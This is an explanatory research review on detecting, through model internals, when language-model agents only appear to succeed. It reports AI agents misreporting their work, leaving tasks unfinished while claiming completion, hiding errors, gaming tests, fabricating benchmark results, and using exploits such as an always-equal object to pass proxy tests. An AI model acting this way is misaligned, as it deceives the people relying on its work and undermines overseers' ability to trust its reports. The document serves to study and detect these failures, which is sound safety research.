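# Early interpretability markers of deceptive and apparent-success-seeking behaviour in language models

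## Looking successful, succeeding, and reading a model's internals

A language model can produce text and files that resemble a completed task without completing it. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, now look for a marker of this behaviour, which would be a measurable internal signal that is present when success is only apparent and absent when it is genuine. Their work draws on earlier studies of deception in language models and bears on a complaint from people who give long programming and research jobs to AI agents, which are models that run commands and edit files with little supervision.

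Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made that complaint in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. In one of his cases, he asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to make a codebase asynchronous so that a user could interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote a plan that listed the changes and called for tests. It then added asynchronous versions of most functions, but left the program running on the old ones, built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model described all this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility.

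When Greenblatt asked how the new code worked, the model did not mention the missing parts. When he asked whether it had actually carried out the conversion, it said it had not. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it did only part of this, again without saying so. Another user, commenting on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes similar behaviour in the next version, Opus 4.6, which adds a new function beside the old one, moves some of the code across and says the job is done. That user had never seen it finish a change that touched more than about a hundred places in the code, or acknowledge that it had not finished.

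### Greenblatt's account

Greenblatt calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking. A model with this tendency "seeks to appear to have performed well" across many kinds of task, if necessary at the expense of other objectives, such as succeeding at the work or reporting it accurately. He labels the idea speculative.

The first behaviour on Greenblatt's list is leaving work unfinished. When given large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and said it had finished. Its reports tended to include long lists of accomplishments, sometimes with tick marks, and the missing parts tended to be hard ones whose absence was not obvious at a glance. If it disclosed a gap at all, it often did so in a limitations section worded in a way that hid that it had skipped a step.

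Other behaviours make a failure harder to notice after it has happened. When Greenblatt or a reviewing model pointed out that an experiment did not follow the instructions, the agent would often keep the experiment and find a new justification for it, such as that it served as a control. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up some new computers and the script printed errors, but the agent reported only that the task was done and named the errors once he asked. In another, agents built a dataset of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions already contained the result of an intermediate step. When asked to show some data, the model displayed a neatly formatted sample without comment, but it identified the flaw at once when asked whether there were any issues. Greenblatt adds, with less confidence, that the models avoid checks that might expose a flaw, writing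 narrow tests that are almost sure to pass and testing whole programs poorly from end to end, even on request.

Greenblatt saw cheating mostly on very hard tasks with no clean automatic score, especially when the shortcut resembled something legitimate. For example, an agent building a software exploit may reasonably simulate one part of the attack while developing another, but he found agents presenting mostly simulated results as full successes. On some groups of such tasks, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, though he does not know how far that rate applies to other work.

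Greenblatt sees the problems on large and difficult tasks, tasks outside ordinary software engineering, and tasks whose results a program cannot easily check. He often runs agents unsupervised for long periods, near the limit of what they can manage. Models also tended to stop early more often as they processed more text. This tendency appeared in Opus 4.5 towards the end of its window of 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and in Opus 4.6 at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 tokens out of a million. He expects that people who work closely with a model on routine code see much less of this behaviour.

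The account rests largely on one person's experience with two models, as Greenblatt acknowledges. He says that he is guessing and "psychologizing" in places, and that for many examples he cannot tell a bad disposition from a lack of skill. A commenter adds some outside support by quoting the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who found that Claude had dropped one source of uncertainty from a plot because it looked too large and had then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. But nobody in the thread offers a controlled measurement of how often this happens. The account also dates quickly. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the exact behaviours would greatly diminish within a year, and another commenter reported that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the post, was already better at finishing what it had started. Greenblatt expects the problem to last longest where even experts struggle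 to judge the work.

### What training rewards, and whether the model pursues it

Greenblatt's main suspect is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. The grader may be a set of software tests, a person or another model. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, gives the quantity that reinforces an action at step t, known as the return:

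Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Mallen notes that language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an attempt. Without discounting (γ = 1), every step's return equals that final reward, so training weights the sentence in which a model oversells its work and the edits that make up the work equally. If overselling helps to persuade the grader, training reinforces it.

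In a notice featuring Greenblatt's post on the forum LessWrong, Ronny Fernandez restates an older argument for the same conclusion. Training can favour one strategy over another only so far as the grader can tell their outputs apart. On a task that is hard to check, the grader cannot tell looking successful from being successful, so it rewards both equally. Looking successful usually takes less effort, so the model drifts towards it. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it predicts behaviour and leaves open what internal mechanism produces it.

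Greenblatt thinks that most of the behaviour may come from a "kludge of motivations" that happened to do well in training, rather than from a single coherent notion of apparent success. Training may have rewarded a model for leaving out a part that would visibly fail, finishing before it hit a length limit, and avoiding tests that might not pass. He compares the result to subconscious drives accompanied by motivated reasoning, and he does not think the models are engaged in deliberate sabotage.

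On a more deflationary reading, the behaviour is a set of reflexes rather than the pursuit of a goal. The model would be producing fixed responses that once earned reward, whether or not they still serve a purpose. The two readings differ in how the model should respond to new information. A model pursuing the reader's approval would drop the padded summary on learning that this reader dislikes padding, whereas a model acting on reflex would keep producing it.

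Greenblatt's observations are mixed evidence on whether this behaviour is a reflex. The model often ignored his instructions to overcome its bias towards stopping early, as one would expect of a reflex. But when he blocked one way of avoiding the work, it tended to find another, such as documenting a problem it should have fixed, citing time limits that did not exist, or treating a budget as a reason to stop. It also yielded far more readily to a hint from a human user than to an objection from an AI reviewer. A single fixed response would not easily explain this flexibility, though many separate habits perhaps could.

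Some commenters think Greenblatt concedes too much to explanations based on subconscious drives. One argues that every behaviour he describes would follow if models were simply doing their best to produce what training would have rewarded. That would fit a model that aims at reward itself and equally one that aims at convincing-looking work. A laboratory employee, called Sam by others in the thread, leans the other way and attributes the problem to learned heuristics rather than active strategy. In Sam's view, current models do not reason about the training process to exploit it, do not plot to cover up their mistakes, and generally admit to them when asked. Greenblatt accepts much of this but thinks some OpenAI models have reasoned about their graders fairly consistently and with moderate competence.

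A model's behaviour in training is not enough to determine what motivates it. Mallen describes three kinds of motivation that can all lead a model to score about equally well: a drive for reward or something close to it, a hidden long-term goal that good scores help it reach, and a set of narrower motives that together produce the same behaviour. If these look alike in the model's behaviour, an observer needs to either test the model in very different situations or examine its internals.

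The dispute also determines what a search of the model's internals could find. A model that pursues apparent success has to compute what the person or program checking the work will notice, and perhaps also the true state of the work. Either computation could supply a marker. A reflex needs neither computation, since a long transcript and a difficult remaining step might be enough to trigger a burst of tick marks. In that case, a search for intent would find nothing, even though the behaviour continued. The network must still register the reflex's trigger, so a search could find that, but a detector built on it would detect circumstances and could fail when they changed.

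When asked directly, the models readily admit that they skipped part of the job. Greenblatt takes these admissions as evidence that the model might know "at some level", and he is right to be tentative, because a model that is asked directly can reread the transcript and work out the answer afresh. The admission therefore proves that the information was recoverable, but leaves open whether it was active when the model reported success. Only a reading of the model's internals taken at the time of the report could show that.

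### Neighbouring failures

Several other failures can create the same false impression. They differ in what the model represents internally, so a useful marker has to distinguish between them.

Honest error is the clearest case. Greenblatt has seen agents get a key fact wrong, apparently because another agent's write-up misled them. An agent misled this way can repeat the falsehood without internally representing it as false.

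Lack of ability is harder to separate from apparent-success-seeking. Wei Dai, replying to Greenblatt, distinguishes an AI that does not try very hard from one that tries and makes "innocent" mistakes. He suspects that innocent mistakes may be the more serious danger because they are harder to see. In his example, an AI working on a difficult problem in alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) produces a solution that looks good both to humans and to itself. An internal signal of concealment could not expose this solution, because the model is not concealing anything. Many real cases are probably mixed. Greenblatt describes models that quietly relax the constraints of a hard task until the result has no value, and he attributes this partly to the models not understanding and partly to their not checking.

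Lying, in the strict sense, means asserting something that one internally represents as false. To stop agents from quitting early, Greenblatt required them to print a set sentence before exiting, which said that they had thoroughly completed the task and gone through the whole checklist. Sometimes they printed it when it was untrue. He calls that statement clearly a lie, although he also writes that he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. Apparent-success-seeking does not require lying. In the asynchronous case, the statement that the old versions remained was true, and the harm came from what it led the reader to assume, so a detector of false statements might not flag it.

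Sycophancy is a tendency to fit an answer to the user's opinions or feelings. For example, a model might praise an essay when the writer asked for criticism. One commenter on Greenblatt's post says many people still get around this by telling the model that some moron wrote the piece. The praise is for the user's work, so the model may not be trying to make its own work look good.

In reward hacking, a model passes the proxy check, the test that grades its work, without doing the intended task. A stricter gold check, which tests for what the developer wanted, would expose this. Mallen's example is a model that writes the expected answers to faulty tests directly into its code. He classes this as a rote pattern, distinct from a general pursuit of reward. Reward hacking overlaps heavily with apparent-success-seeking, but not completely. A model can hack a test and then disclose the hack in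 its report, and it can oversell a piece of writing that no test grades.

### What there is to read inside a model

A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model runs to several thousand entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer the model computes an update for every token, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens and partly by transforming the token's own vector, and it adds the update to what was already there. If h is a token's vector as it enters a layer and u is that layer's update, the vector that leaves the layer is

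h′ = h + u

Researchers call this running total the residual stream because every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. A sampling step picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. A 60-layer model writing a 1,000-token report produces 60,000 activations, each thousands of numbers long, and a single number in them usually has no meaning that a person can name.

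Much of the work on markers relies on the hypothesis that a model represents many concepts as directions in its activations. A direction is a vector v of the same length as the activation h. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single number, h·v, which measures how strongly the activation expresses the concept. Suppose that some direction stands for "this step failed". In the case of the setup script, h·v should rise where the script prints its errors. If it is still high hundreds of tokens later, when the model writes that the task is done, the report conflicts with the internal state, and that conflict is a candidate marker.

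Researchers can look for such directions with a probe, a small classifier fitted to labelled activations, or with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a learned dictionary. Both methods rely on the hypothesis, so they share its weakness. A concept that matters to people may have no direction of its own in a given model, and a direction that seems to mean "this step failed" may instead track the word "error".

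### Why the text may not be enough

Since a direct question so often brings out the truth, a simpler alternative to reading a model's internals might be to have a second model review the first. Greenblatt has tried this at length. A reviewer told to distrust existing write-ups gives a reasonable picture in simple cases. But reviewers miss much more when nobody tells them what type of cheating to look for, and a persuasive write-up has occasionally fooled even a reviewer that was looking for that exact cheat. Agents that launch their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that soften the review. The reviewers' scores could also be a poor guide to progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. By his own estimate, Greenblatt's tailored mixture of prompts and reviews removed about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of another, and it took human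 judgement to set up.

Reviewers can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before their answer. It reveals a good deal when a model has to plan something complicated, but it may reveal little about a habit. Greenblatt reports that Opus 4.5 typically dropped parts of a task without giving any reason in the transcript. Another commenter built a small training environment for a word game in which a model must pair words that occur together in common phrases, and a second model judges the result. The player can trick the judge by stressing how common its phrases are, even when they are not. Models learn to do this, and the commenter reports that they usually leave the trick out of their written reasoning. This is a toy setting and the comment gives no rates, but it reproduces on a small scale the behaviour that Greenblatt complains of.

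The way models generate text gives a reason to expect such omissions. A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, and for each token its layers do a large amount of computation that does not appear in the text. A step simple enough to fit into that computation need not be written out. Reading the activations could in principle detect it, which is the main argument for examining them.

### Three senses of "early"

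A marker may count as early because it appears before a single piece of work is finished. In the asynchronous case, some time passed between the agent adding its unused functions and writing its report. A signal in that interval would let a supervising program halt the agent or call in a reviewer before anyone relied on the result. A signal that appears only once the report is complete can still help an auditor, but it cannot prevent the first mistake.

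"Early" can also refer to training. Developers save copies of a model, often called snapshots, during training, and can examine them for an internal change that precedes any visible misconduct. A case from the discussion of Greenblatt's post shows why this would be valuable. Early snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in rare instances took active steps to conceal their mistakes, and Anthropic stated that it had seen no clear instance in the final version. Sam, the laboratory employee, grants that one might wonder whether the model had stopped concealing its mistakes or had become better at it. He finds the second explanation very unlikely, but behavioural tests cannot fully exclude it. If researchers had a trustworthy marker of concealment, they could check whether it faded across snapshots along with the behaviour.

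Finally, the research is at an early stage. Most of the evidence comes from small studies and developers' reports on their own models, and a signal that works in one study may be specific to the model, the task or the way the researchers produced their examples.

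## Choosing the internal state to look for and building examples of it

A success is merely apparent when the work passes someone's check without accomplishing the task it was meant to. A model's activations can reflect only the model's own view of the work, the check and the task. Researchers therefore have to choose an internal state that should accompany apparent success, then collect examples with and without it. At least six states are plausible candidates.

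| Candidate state | What a strong signal would suggest | What it would miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate that the work is wrong | A report of success contradicts the model's own assessment | Misses sincere mistakes; also appears when a model fails and admits it |
| Prediction that the work will pass | The model expects the check to accept its output | Appears in genuine success too, so it separates nothing by itself |
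| Reasoning about an exploit | The model has found a specific way past the check | Misses overselling and unfinished work that involve no exploit; also appears when a model warns someone about a loophole |
| Grader awareness | The model represents being scored and what the scorer checks | Misses habits that need no thought of a grader; also appears in honest work on graded tasks |
| Concealment | The model is keeping a known problem out of its report | Misses omissions that come from habit; also appears when a model keeps a legitimate secret |
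| Recognition of cheating | The model classes its own action as breaking the rules | Misses shortcuts that the model has come to regard as legitimate; also appears when it considers cheating and refuses |

Some of these states have at least preliminary support. The probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) use a model's activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, before it starts answering, to predict whether it will succeed at the problem. But a signal this early cannot be an assessment of the finished answer, and it may only reflect the problem's estimated difficulty.

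Different models may also cheat in different internal states. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an environment in which DeepSeek v4 Pro, an open-weight model, had to make a chart render in under 150 milliseconds without changing its appearance. The model was told to mark the change as ready only if it succeeded, but the automated test of speed and appearance was out of service. In one run, the model reached 143 milliseconds by spoiling the chart, noted in its reasoning that nothing would check this, and marked the change as ready.

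The experimenters reran the end of that run many times from a point just before the decision. The cheating disappeared when they inserted a notice that the test was working again, but a notice that it was still out of service made little difference. The model's prediction about the check therefore helped cause this cheat, so the cheat was not a fixed reflex. They claim only that such cases exist, and they found this one to be rare, occurring in 2 of 77 runs.

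GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, described its own shortcuts as cheating. In one task, it was told to fix a large number of programming errors and often found a way around fixing them. The experimenters then asked whether the task was fully complete and correct. In 92% of cases, the model acknowledged in its private reasoning that it was not, but it disclosed this in its answer in only 33%. A marker of concealment might work on that model but might detect nothing in DeepSeek v4 Pro, which invented benchmark results in 109 of 691 replies to an automated reviewer. Its written reasoning typically contained no plan to deceive.

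### The PRIME study

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured several candidate states in models that were learning to cheat at programming. They use the title's initials, PRIME, for an ability with three parts:

- **Task-correctness assessment:** judging whether a solution does the intended task.
- **Proxy-outcome prediction:** predicting whether the proxy check will accept the solution.
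- **Exploit reasoning:** identifying a specific way to pass the proxy check without doing the task.

A model can use this ability honestly, since programmers also need it to write thorough tests. The study therefore concerns a capability that reward hacking may rely on, and having it is not evidence of cheating.

The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model with 14 billion parameters. Beigi and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on about 3,200 problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks, and kept roughly 1,350 others for calibration, probing and testing. The reward was the fraction of proxy tests that the model's program passed. These tests were incomplete, and there were three ways to pass them without solving the problem. One was to return an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so that every comparison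 with the expected answer succeeded. The gold check ran the complete tests, and its score did not affect the reward.

During training, the proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, close to 65% of the model's solutions were hacks.

#### The fixed diagnostic set

Beigi and colleagues assembled a fixed set of problems with candidate solutions and showed the same pairs to every snapshot, because comparing snapshots on the programs each one writes would mix up changes in the model with changes in the programs. They sorted the solutions by proxy score R and gold score R*, which both run from 0 to 1.

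| Class of solution | Proxy score R | Gold score R* |
|---|---|---|
| Robust honest | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Narrow honest | 0.8 or more | Between 0.1 and 0.8 |
| Hack | 0.8 or more | Below 0.1 |
| Ordinary failure | Below 0.8 | Any |

These thresholds are easy to apply, but they do not depend on how the solution came about. A careless program that happens to pass the incomplete tests therefore counts as a hack if it fails nearly all the complete ones, while a deliberate exploit that does not work counts as an ordinary failure.

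#### How the researchers built the probes

For each pair, the researchers asked the snapshot whether the solution was correct, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether it could pass by some specific mechanism despite failing the task. Two other models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 to 5. After the researchers reduced the scores to high or low, the two judges agreed on 94% of audited cases, and their averaged label matched human annotators' labels on 92%.

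To get an internal measure, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the question, before the snapshot began its answer. For each part of PRIME and each layer, they averaged the activations that preceded high-scoring answers and subtracted the average for low-scoring ones:

v = mean(h | score ≥ 4) − mean(h | score ≤ 1)

They calculated these directions at step 200, when high and low scores were both plentiful, and then froze them. For any snapshot, the strength of the state is the projection of its activation onto the frozen direction:

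s = (v·h) / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v.

AUROC, the usual measure of how well such a score separates two groups, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. On held-out pairs, AUROC peaked at 0.86 for task-correctness assessment, 0.90 for proxy-outcome prediction and 0.85 for exploit reasoning. It fell only slightly, to between 0.81 and 0.86, on types of exploit that the researchers left out when calculating the directions. Directions calculated from shuffled labels performed near chance.

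#### What changed before the hacking

The three parts appeared in a fixed order, all well before sustained hacking, which the researchers defined as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations.

| Part of PRIME | Step at which activations showed it | Step at which answers showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Task-correctness assessment | 22 | 27 |
| Proxy-outcome prediction | 43 | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | 96 | 103 |

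Sustained hacking began at about step 164. Beigi and colleagues also calculated a combined score, the share of hacks in the diagnostic set for which a snapshot's answers scored at least 4 on all three parts. This score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

The combined score helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate showed. Snapshots that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later. Snapshots that already hacked between 15% and 30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%. This is the most useful result for early warning, but it is based on the model's written answers to questions. The researchers did not make the same forecast from activations.

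The model kept the capability to hack after it had mostly stopped hacking. When the researchers switched a snapshot from the proxy reward to the gold reward at about step 180, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its combined score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the proxy reward, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps. A detector that measures this capability would have kept flagging a model that had almost stopped cheating. The flag would have been wrong about the model's current work, but it would have been a fair warning that the model could relapse quickly. Under a random reward, the score drifted back towards its starting level of about 0.15.

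#### Interventions and other models

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers removed them from the activations, at one layer for each part. Removing all three cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Programming accuracy with no evaluator involved fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing a direction associated with coding success cut it to 0.44.

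However, the intervention did not turn hacks into good solutions. It also suppressed the narrow honest solutions and produced more ordinary failures. The directions seem to support work aimed at an evaluator in general, including cheating.

The researchers repeated the training on other models. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 ended with a combined score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, compared with 0.62 and 48% for the 7-billion version and 0.78 and 65% for the 14-billion version. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the OLMo and Llama families gave results similar to Qwen's. The instruction-tuned Llama model had the highest combined score of the models compared, 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models, which is another case of a model not fully using a capability it has.

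#### What the scores measure

The judges' scoring rules make the results harder to interpret as evidence of self-knowledge. An answer earns 5 for task-correctness assessment if it gives a clear assessment with specific reasons, whatever the verdict. A snapshot's detailed argument that a hack is correct can therefore score as high as an explanation of why the hack is wrong.

In the same study, task-correctness assessment had appeared by step 27, but at step 40 the model's reasoning still defended 82% of the hacks in the diagnostic set as correct and acknowledged only 11% as wrong. By step 200, it defended 14% and acknowledged 74%. The early rise may therefore mean that the model was becoming more likely to judge solutions, well before it judged the hacks accurately.

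The timing of the internal signals is also less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers took directions from step 200 and applied them to much earlier snapshots, and their tracking score averages over the whole diagnostic set, so a general shift in the activations during training could look like a state gradually appearing. The activations changed only 4 to 7 steps before the written answers did.

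The questions mention a limited evaluator and ask for a mechanism, so they may also have suggested ideas that then appeared in the model's reasoning. About a third of the exploit mechanisms that the model could identify when asked directly were missing from its chain of thought. But these answers, like the admissions that Greenblatt obtained, don't establish what was active in the model when it wrote the hack. The ablation is better evidence of that because it changed what the model submitted.

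### An illustration: predicted pass minus estimated correctness

A marker could combine two states, the prediction that work will pass and the estimate that it is correct:

gap = predicted pass − estimated correctness

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the idea. They assume that a researcher has converted both internal signals to probabilities.

| Case | Predicted pass | Estimated correctness | Gap |
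|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent success | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Honest failure | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Genuine success | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sincere error | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Subtracting estimated correctness from predicted pass improves on either signal alone. Predicted pass is high in both genuine and apparent success, and estimated correctness is low in both honest failure and apparent success. The difference is high only when the model expects to pass with work that it estimates to be wrong.

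A gap marker cannot detect a model that wrongly believes its work is right, which is the kind of mistake that worried Dai. For the same reason, the marker might have missed most of the hacks at step 40 of the PRIME training, if the model's internal estimate matched its written reasoning.

Motivated reasoning is a harder case. In another run described in *Why do models task game*, an overloaded computer gave DeepSeek v4 Pro erratic timings for the chart, none of them below 150 milliseconds. The model set them aside, added up its own rough estimates to get 149 milliseconds, and marked the change as ready. It did this more often when told that the automated test was working again (55 of 57 reruns) than without that notice (73 of 96). It reasoned that it could try again if the test failed.

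A model might act this way if its own reasoning had led it to represent the work as good enough, in which case the gap would be close to zero. Its activations might instead still have encoded a low estimate that the written reasoning overrode. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, so this case would be an informative test for a probe.

The gap can also give false alarms. A model that finds a weakness in the tests, tells the user about it and submits the work anyway has a large gap but has hidden nothing. Catching these false alarms would require comparing the signal with the model's report. Beigi and colleagues also do not supply the two quantities needed to compute the gap, because their first two parts give high scores to any clear judgement, favourable or not. A researcher would need new labels that record whether each judgement is favourable.

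### Labelling the examples

The basic labelling design runs a proxy check and a gold check on every piece of work. Work that passes both is a genuine success, and work that passes only the proxy check is a candidate for apparent success. Work that fails both is a failure that the model may admit or hide. Work that passes only the gold check usually means the proxy check is faulty, but it is still useful because it separates being wrong from expecting to fail.

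*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows what goes wrong when a dataset lacks some of these combinations. In its task, a model should give the true answer to an ally and the opposite answer to a rival, and each question has only two possible answers. If a researcher trains a probe on the ally cases alone, the true answer and the answer that the task prescribes are always the same, so the data don't determine which one the probe detects. In the rival cases the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to one. A score of 0.1 for truth would look as if the model had lost track of the truth, but the probe would also score 0.9 for the prescribed answer and might be detecting that instead.

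The same confusion would affect a probe for apparent success if every training solution that passed the proxy check also passed the gold check, because "this is correct" and "this will pass" would have identical labels. To tell the two concepts apart, researchers need training data that includes hacks, which pass the proxy check but fail the gold check.

#### Honest failures and failed attempts

A dataset with no honest failures has the opposite problem, because a marker that seems to detect apparent success might detect any failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) identifies honest failures in customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a program compares the final state of a database with what the task required. It uses text patterns in the agent's last message to sort 1,730 failed conversations into 616 false claims of success, 753 honest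 failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Human labels agreed with the patterns on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

A detector trained on labels taken from an agent's wording might learn only the words that the patterns look for. Advani therefore repeated the work on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field. This gave 1,425 false successes and 454 honest failures without anyone interpreting the agents' language. Advani left out two agent designs that wrote "success" every time they finished, because their entries gave no information about how they assessed their work.

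Failed attempts at cheating should be labelled too. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 programming attempts by Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, for *HACKTRACE* and gave each attempt two labels. The first recorded whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as an altered test or a memorised answer. The second recorded whether the shortcut had worked, meaning that the program passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set of 12 tests.

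The choice of label had a large effect on problems where the model could edit the tests. Detectors trained to find shortcuts ranked them above other attempts at the same problem with an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.998. Detectors trained only on successful exploits scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at finding shortcuts, often far worse than guessing. The test data for these problems contained 2,478 shortcuts but 333 successful exploits, so most shortcuts counted as negative examples under the narrower label. Training on that label in effect taught the detectors to give most shortcuts a low score. The gap was much smaller on problems where the model could not edit the tests and its exploits worked more often.

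#### Difficulty, length and topic

Models are more likely to cheat on problems they cannot solve, so a probe for cheating may instead detect how hard a problem is. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) measures this overlap in a different setting, predicting which physics problems would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. The purpose-built probe reached an AUROC of about 0.76, but a probe for whether the model would answer correctly reached 0.766. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty reached 0.727, which the study could not reliably distinguish from the purpose-built probe's result with only 135 groups of problems.

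The best control for difficulty is to compare honest and dishonest attempts at the same problem by the same model, which also controls for topic. In Jiang and colleagues' data, three problems supplied 80% of the successful exploits on editable tests, so a detector could do well by recognising those problems. They trained a small code-reading model to find successful exploits. It scored 0.929 when they compared attempts across all problems, but 0.737 when they compared only attempts at the same problem.

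Length needs a separate control, because a program that prints memorised answers may be shorter than one that works them out. The stage of the work also needs one, because a model may turn to shortcuts only after earlier attempts have failed. Jiang and colleagues checked the effect of stage by repeating their comparison with only attempts that ended on the same turn, and most of their results changed little.

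#### Prompts and data splits

The honest and dishonest examples should use the same prompt. If only the dishonest examples come from a prompt that tells the model to cheat, a probe can separate the two classes by detecting that instruction, which is still present in the activations when the model writes its answer. In the PRIME study, each question was worded the same way for every candidate solution, and in the work of Jiang and colleagues, each version of the coding environment used one prompt for both honest and dishonest attempts.

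Researchers also have to put all attempts at a given task in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a probe can memorise what a bad solution looks like for a problem it saw in training. Jiang and colleagues trained on 375 problems and tested on 315 others. Advani similarly split the data by task and repeated this over five random splits.

Even with careful labels, a marker may not reflect a hidden state. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a detector that used 22 simple features of the finished files reached an AUROC of 0.985. The best single detector that used activations from the model's own writing of the code reached 0.987, and detectors that needed an extra pass through the model reached up to 0.998. Since the labels describe the files, the activations may have been informative mainly because the model was writing a shortcut, and any awareness of cheating may have added little.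 Advani's detectors, which used only word frequencies or the sequence of actions, reached 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. A marker drawn from activations has to outperform such simple methods to show that it reveals more than the visible work does.

### Instructed, trained and natural examples

The easiest way to get examples of deception is to instruct the model to deceive. The researcher knows what the model was told to do and can produce as many cases as needed. But the model may represent that it was asked to do this without representing that it is deceiving the person who asked. Evidence on whether instructed deception differs internally from uninstructed deception is unsettled. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports an apparent difference that did not recur in other model families.

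Giving a model permission to cheat falls between telling it to cheat and leaving it to choose freely. Jiang and colleagues told their model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". Where the model could not edit the tests, they also told it that a program that recognised the example inputs and printed the expected answers would count as a success. A model that cheats under these prompts has not broken its instructions, so the resulting examples are better evidence about shortcuts than about deception.

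When the researchers removed this permission, the share of attempts with shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9%, or 37 of 4,000. On problems with editable tests, removing "by any means necessary" did not lower the rate, which was 19.5% without the phrase and 16.3% with it. The opportunity to edit the tests seems to have been enough to lead to shortcuts on these problems. The shortcuts taken there under neutral prompts are more convincing examples of spontaneous cheating, and the researchers could collect many of them.

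Another approach is to train a model to cheat. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then gave both the same prompts. They trained their classifier to tell which copy had produced an activation. This controls for the prompt, but an honest answer from the hack-trained copy still counts as a positive example. The classifier could also succeed by detecting any trace of the fine-tuning, including a change of style.

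Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the classifier on model copies whose training data contained between 5% and 90% hacking examples. Its scores generally rose with that share, which would happen whether it detected hacking or only exposure to the hacking data. Its agreement with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers themselves is better evidence that it detects hacking. Across these copies and the one trained entirely on hacking examples, agreement measured by F1 (a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, with 1 as perfect) ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

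A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that such training can leave an obvious signature in the activations, which would make internal methods look better than they would on a realistic model. It proposes two checks. One measures how easily a classifier can tell the trained model's reasoning on ordinary mathematics problems from the original model's. The other translates the difference between the two models' activations into tokens and counts how many relate to the trained behaviour. If many do, the behaviour is artificially easy to detect in that organism.

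The PRIME training is more natural than fine-tuning on finished hacks, because the model had to discover which exploits earned reward. But the researchers knew about the weaknesses in the tests and had chosen to leave them open.

Naturally occurring examples avoid these artefacts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has observed agents modifying tests or scoring code and finding existing answers during evaluations, according to NIST, the US standards agency. But natural cases can be rare (2 in 77 for the chart task), and someone has to find and label them afterwards. They also tend to cluster on difficult tasks, which brings back the problem of matching. Public collections often contain only transcripts. Several of the models in Advani's data are closed, so outside researchers can read what those agents wrote but cannot record their activations.

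A sensible compromise is to use instructed or trained examples to find a candidate marker and keep natural examples for the final test. When there are too few natural examples, neutral prompts that give the model a real opportunity to cheat may be the best source for that test.

### Work that is hard to check

All of these labels depend on a gold check, which may not exist for the tasks that worry Greenblatt most. Hidden tests can't show whether a research plan is sound or an argument is original. Greenblatt also says in the Redwood Research post that models seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. Labels for such work would therefore have to distinguish low effort from work made to look better than it is.

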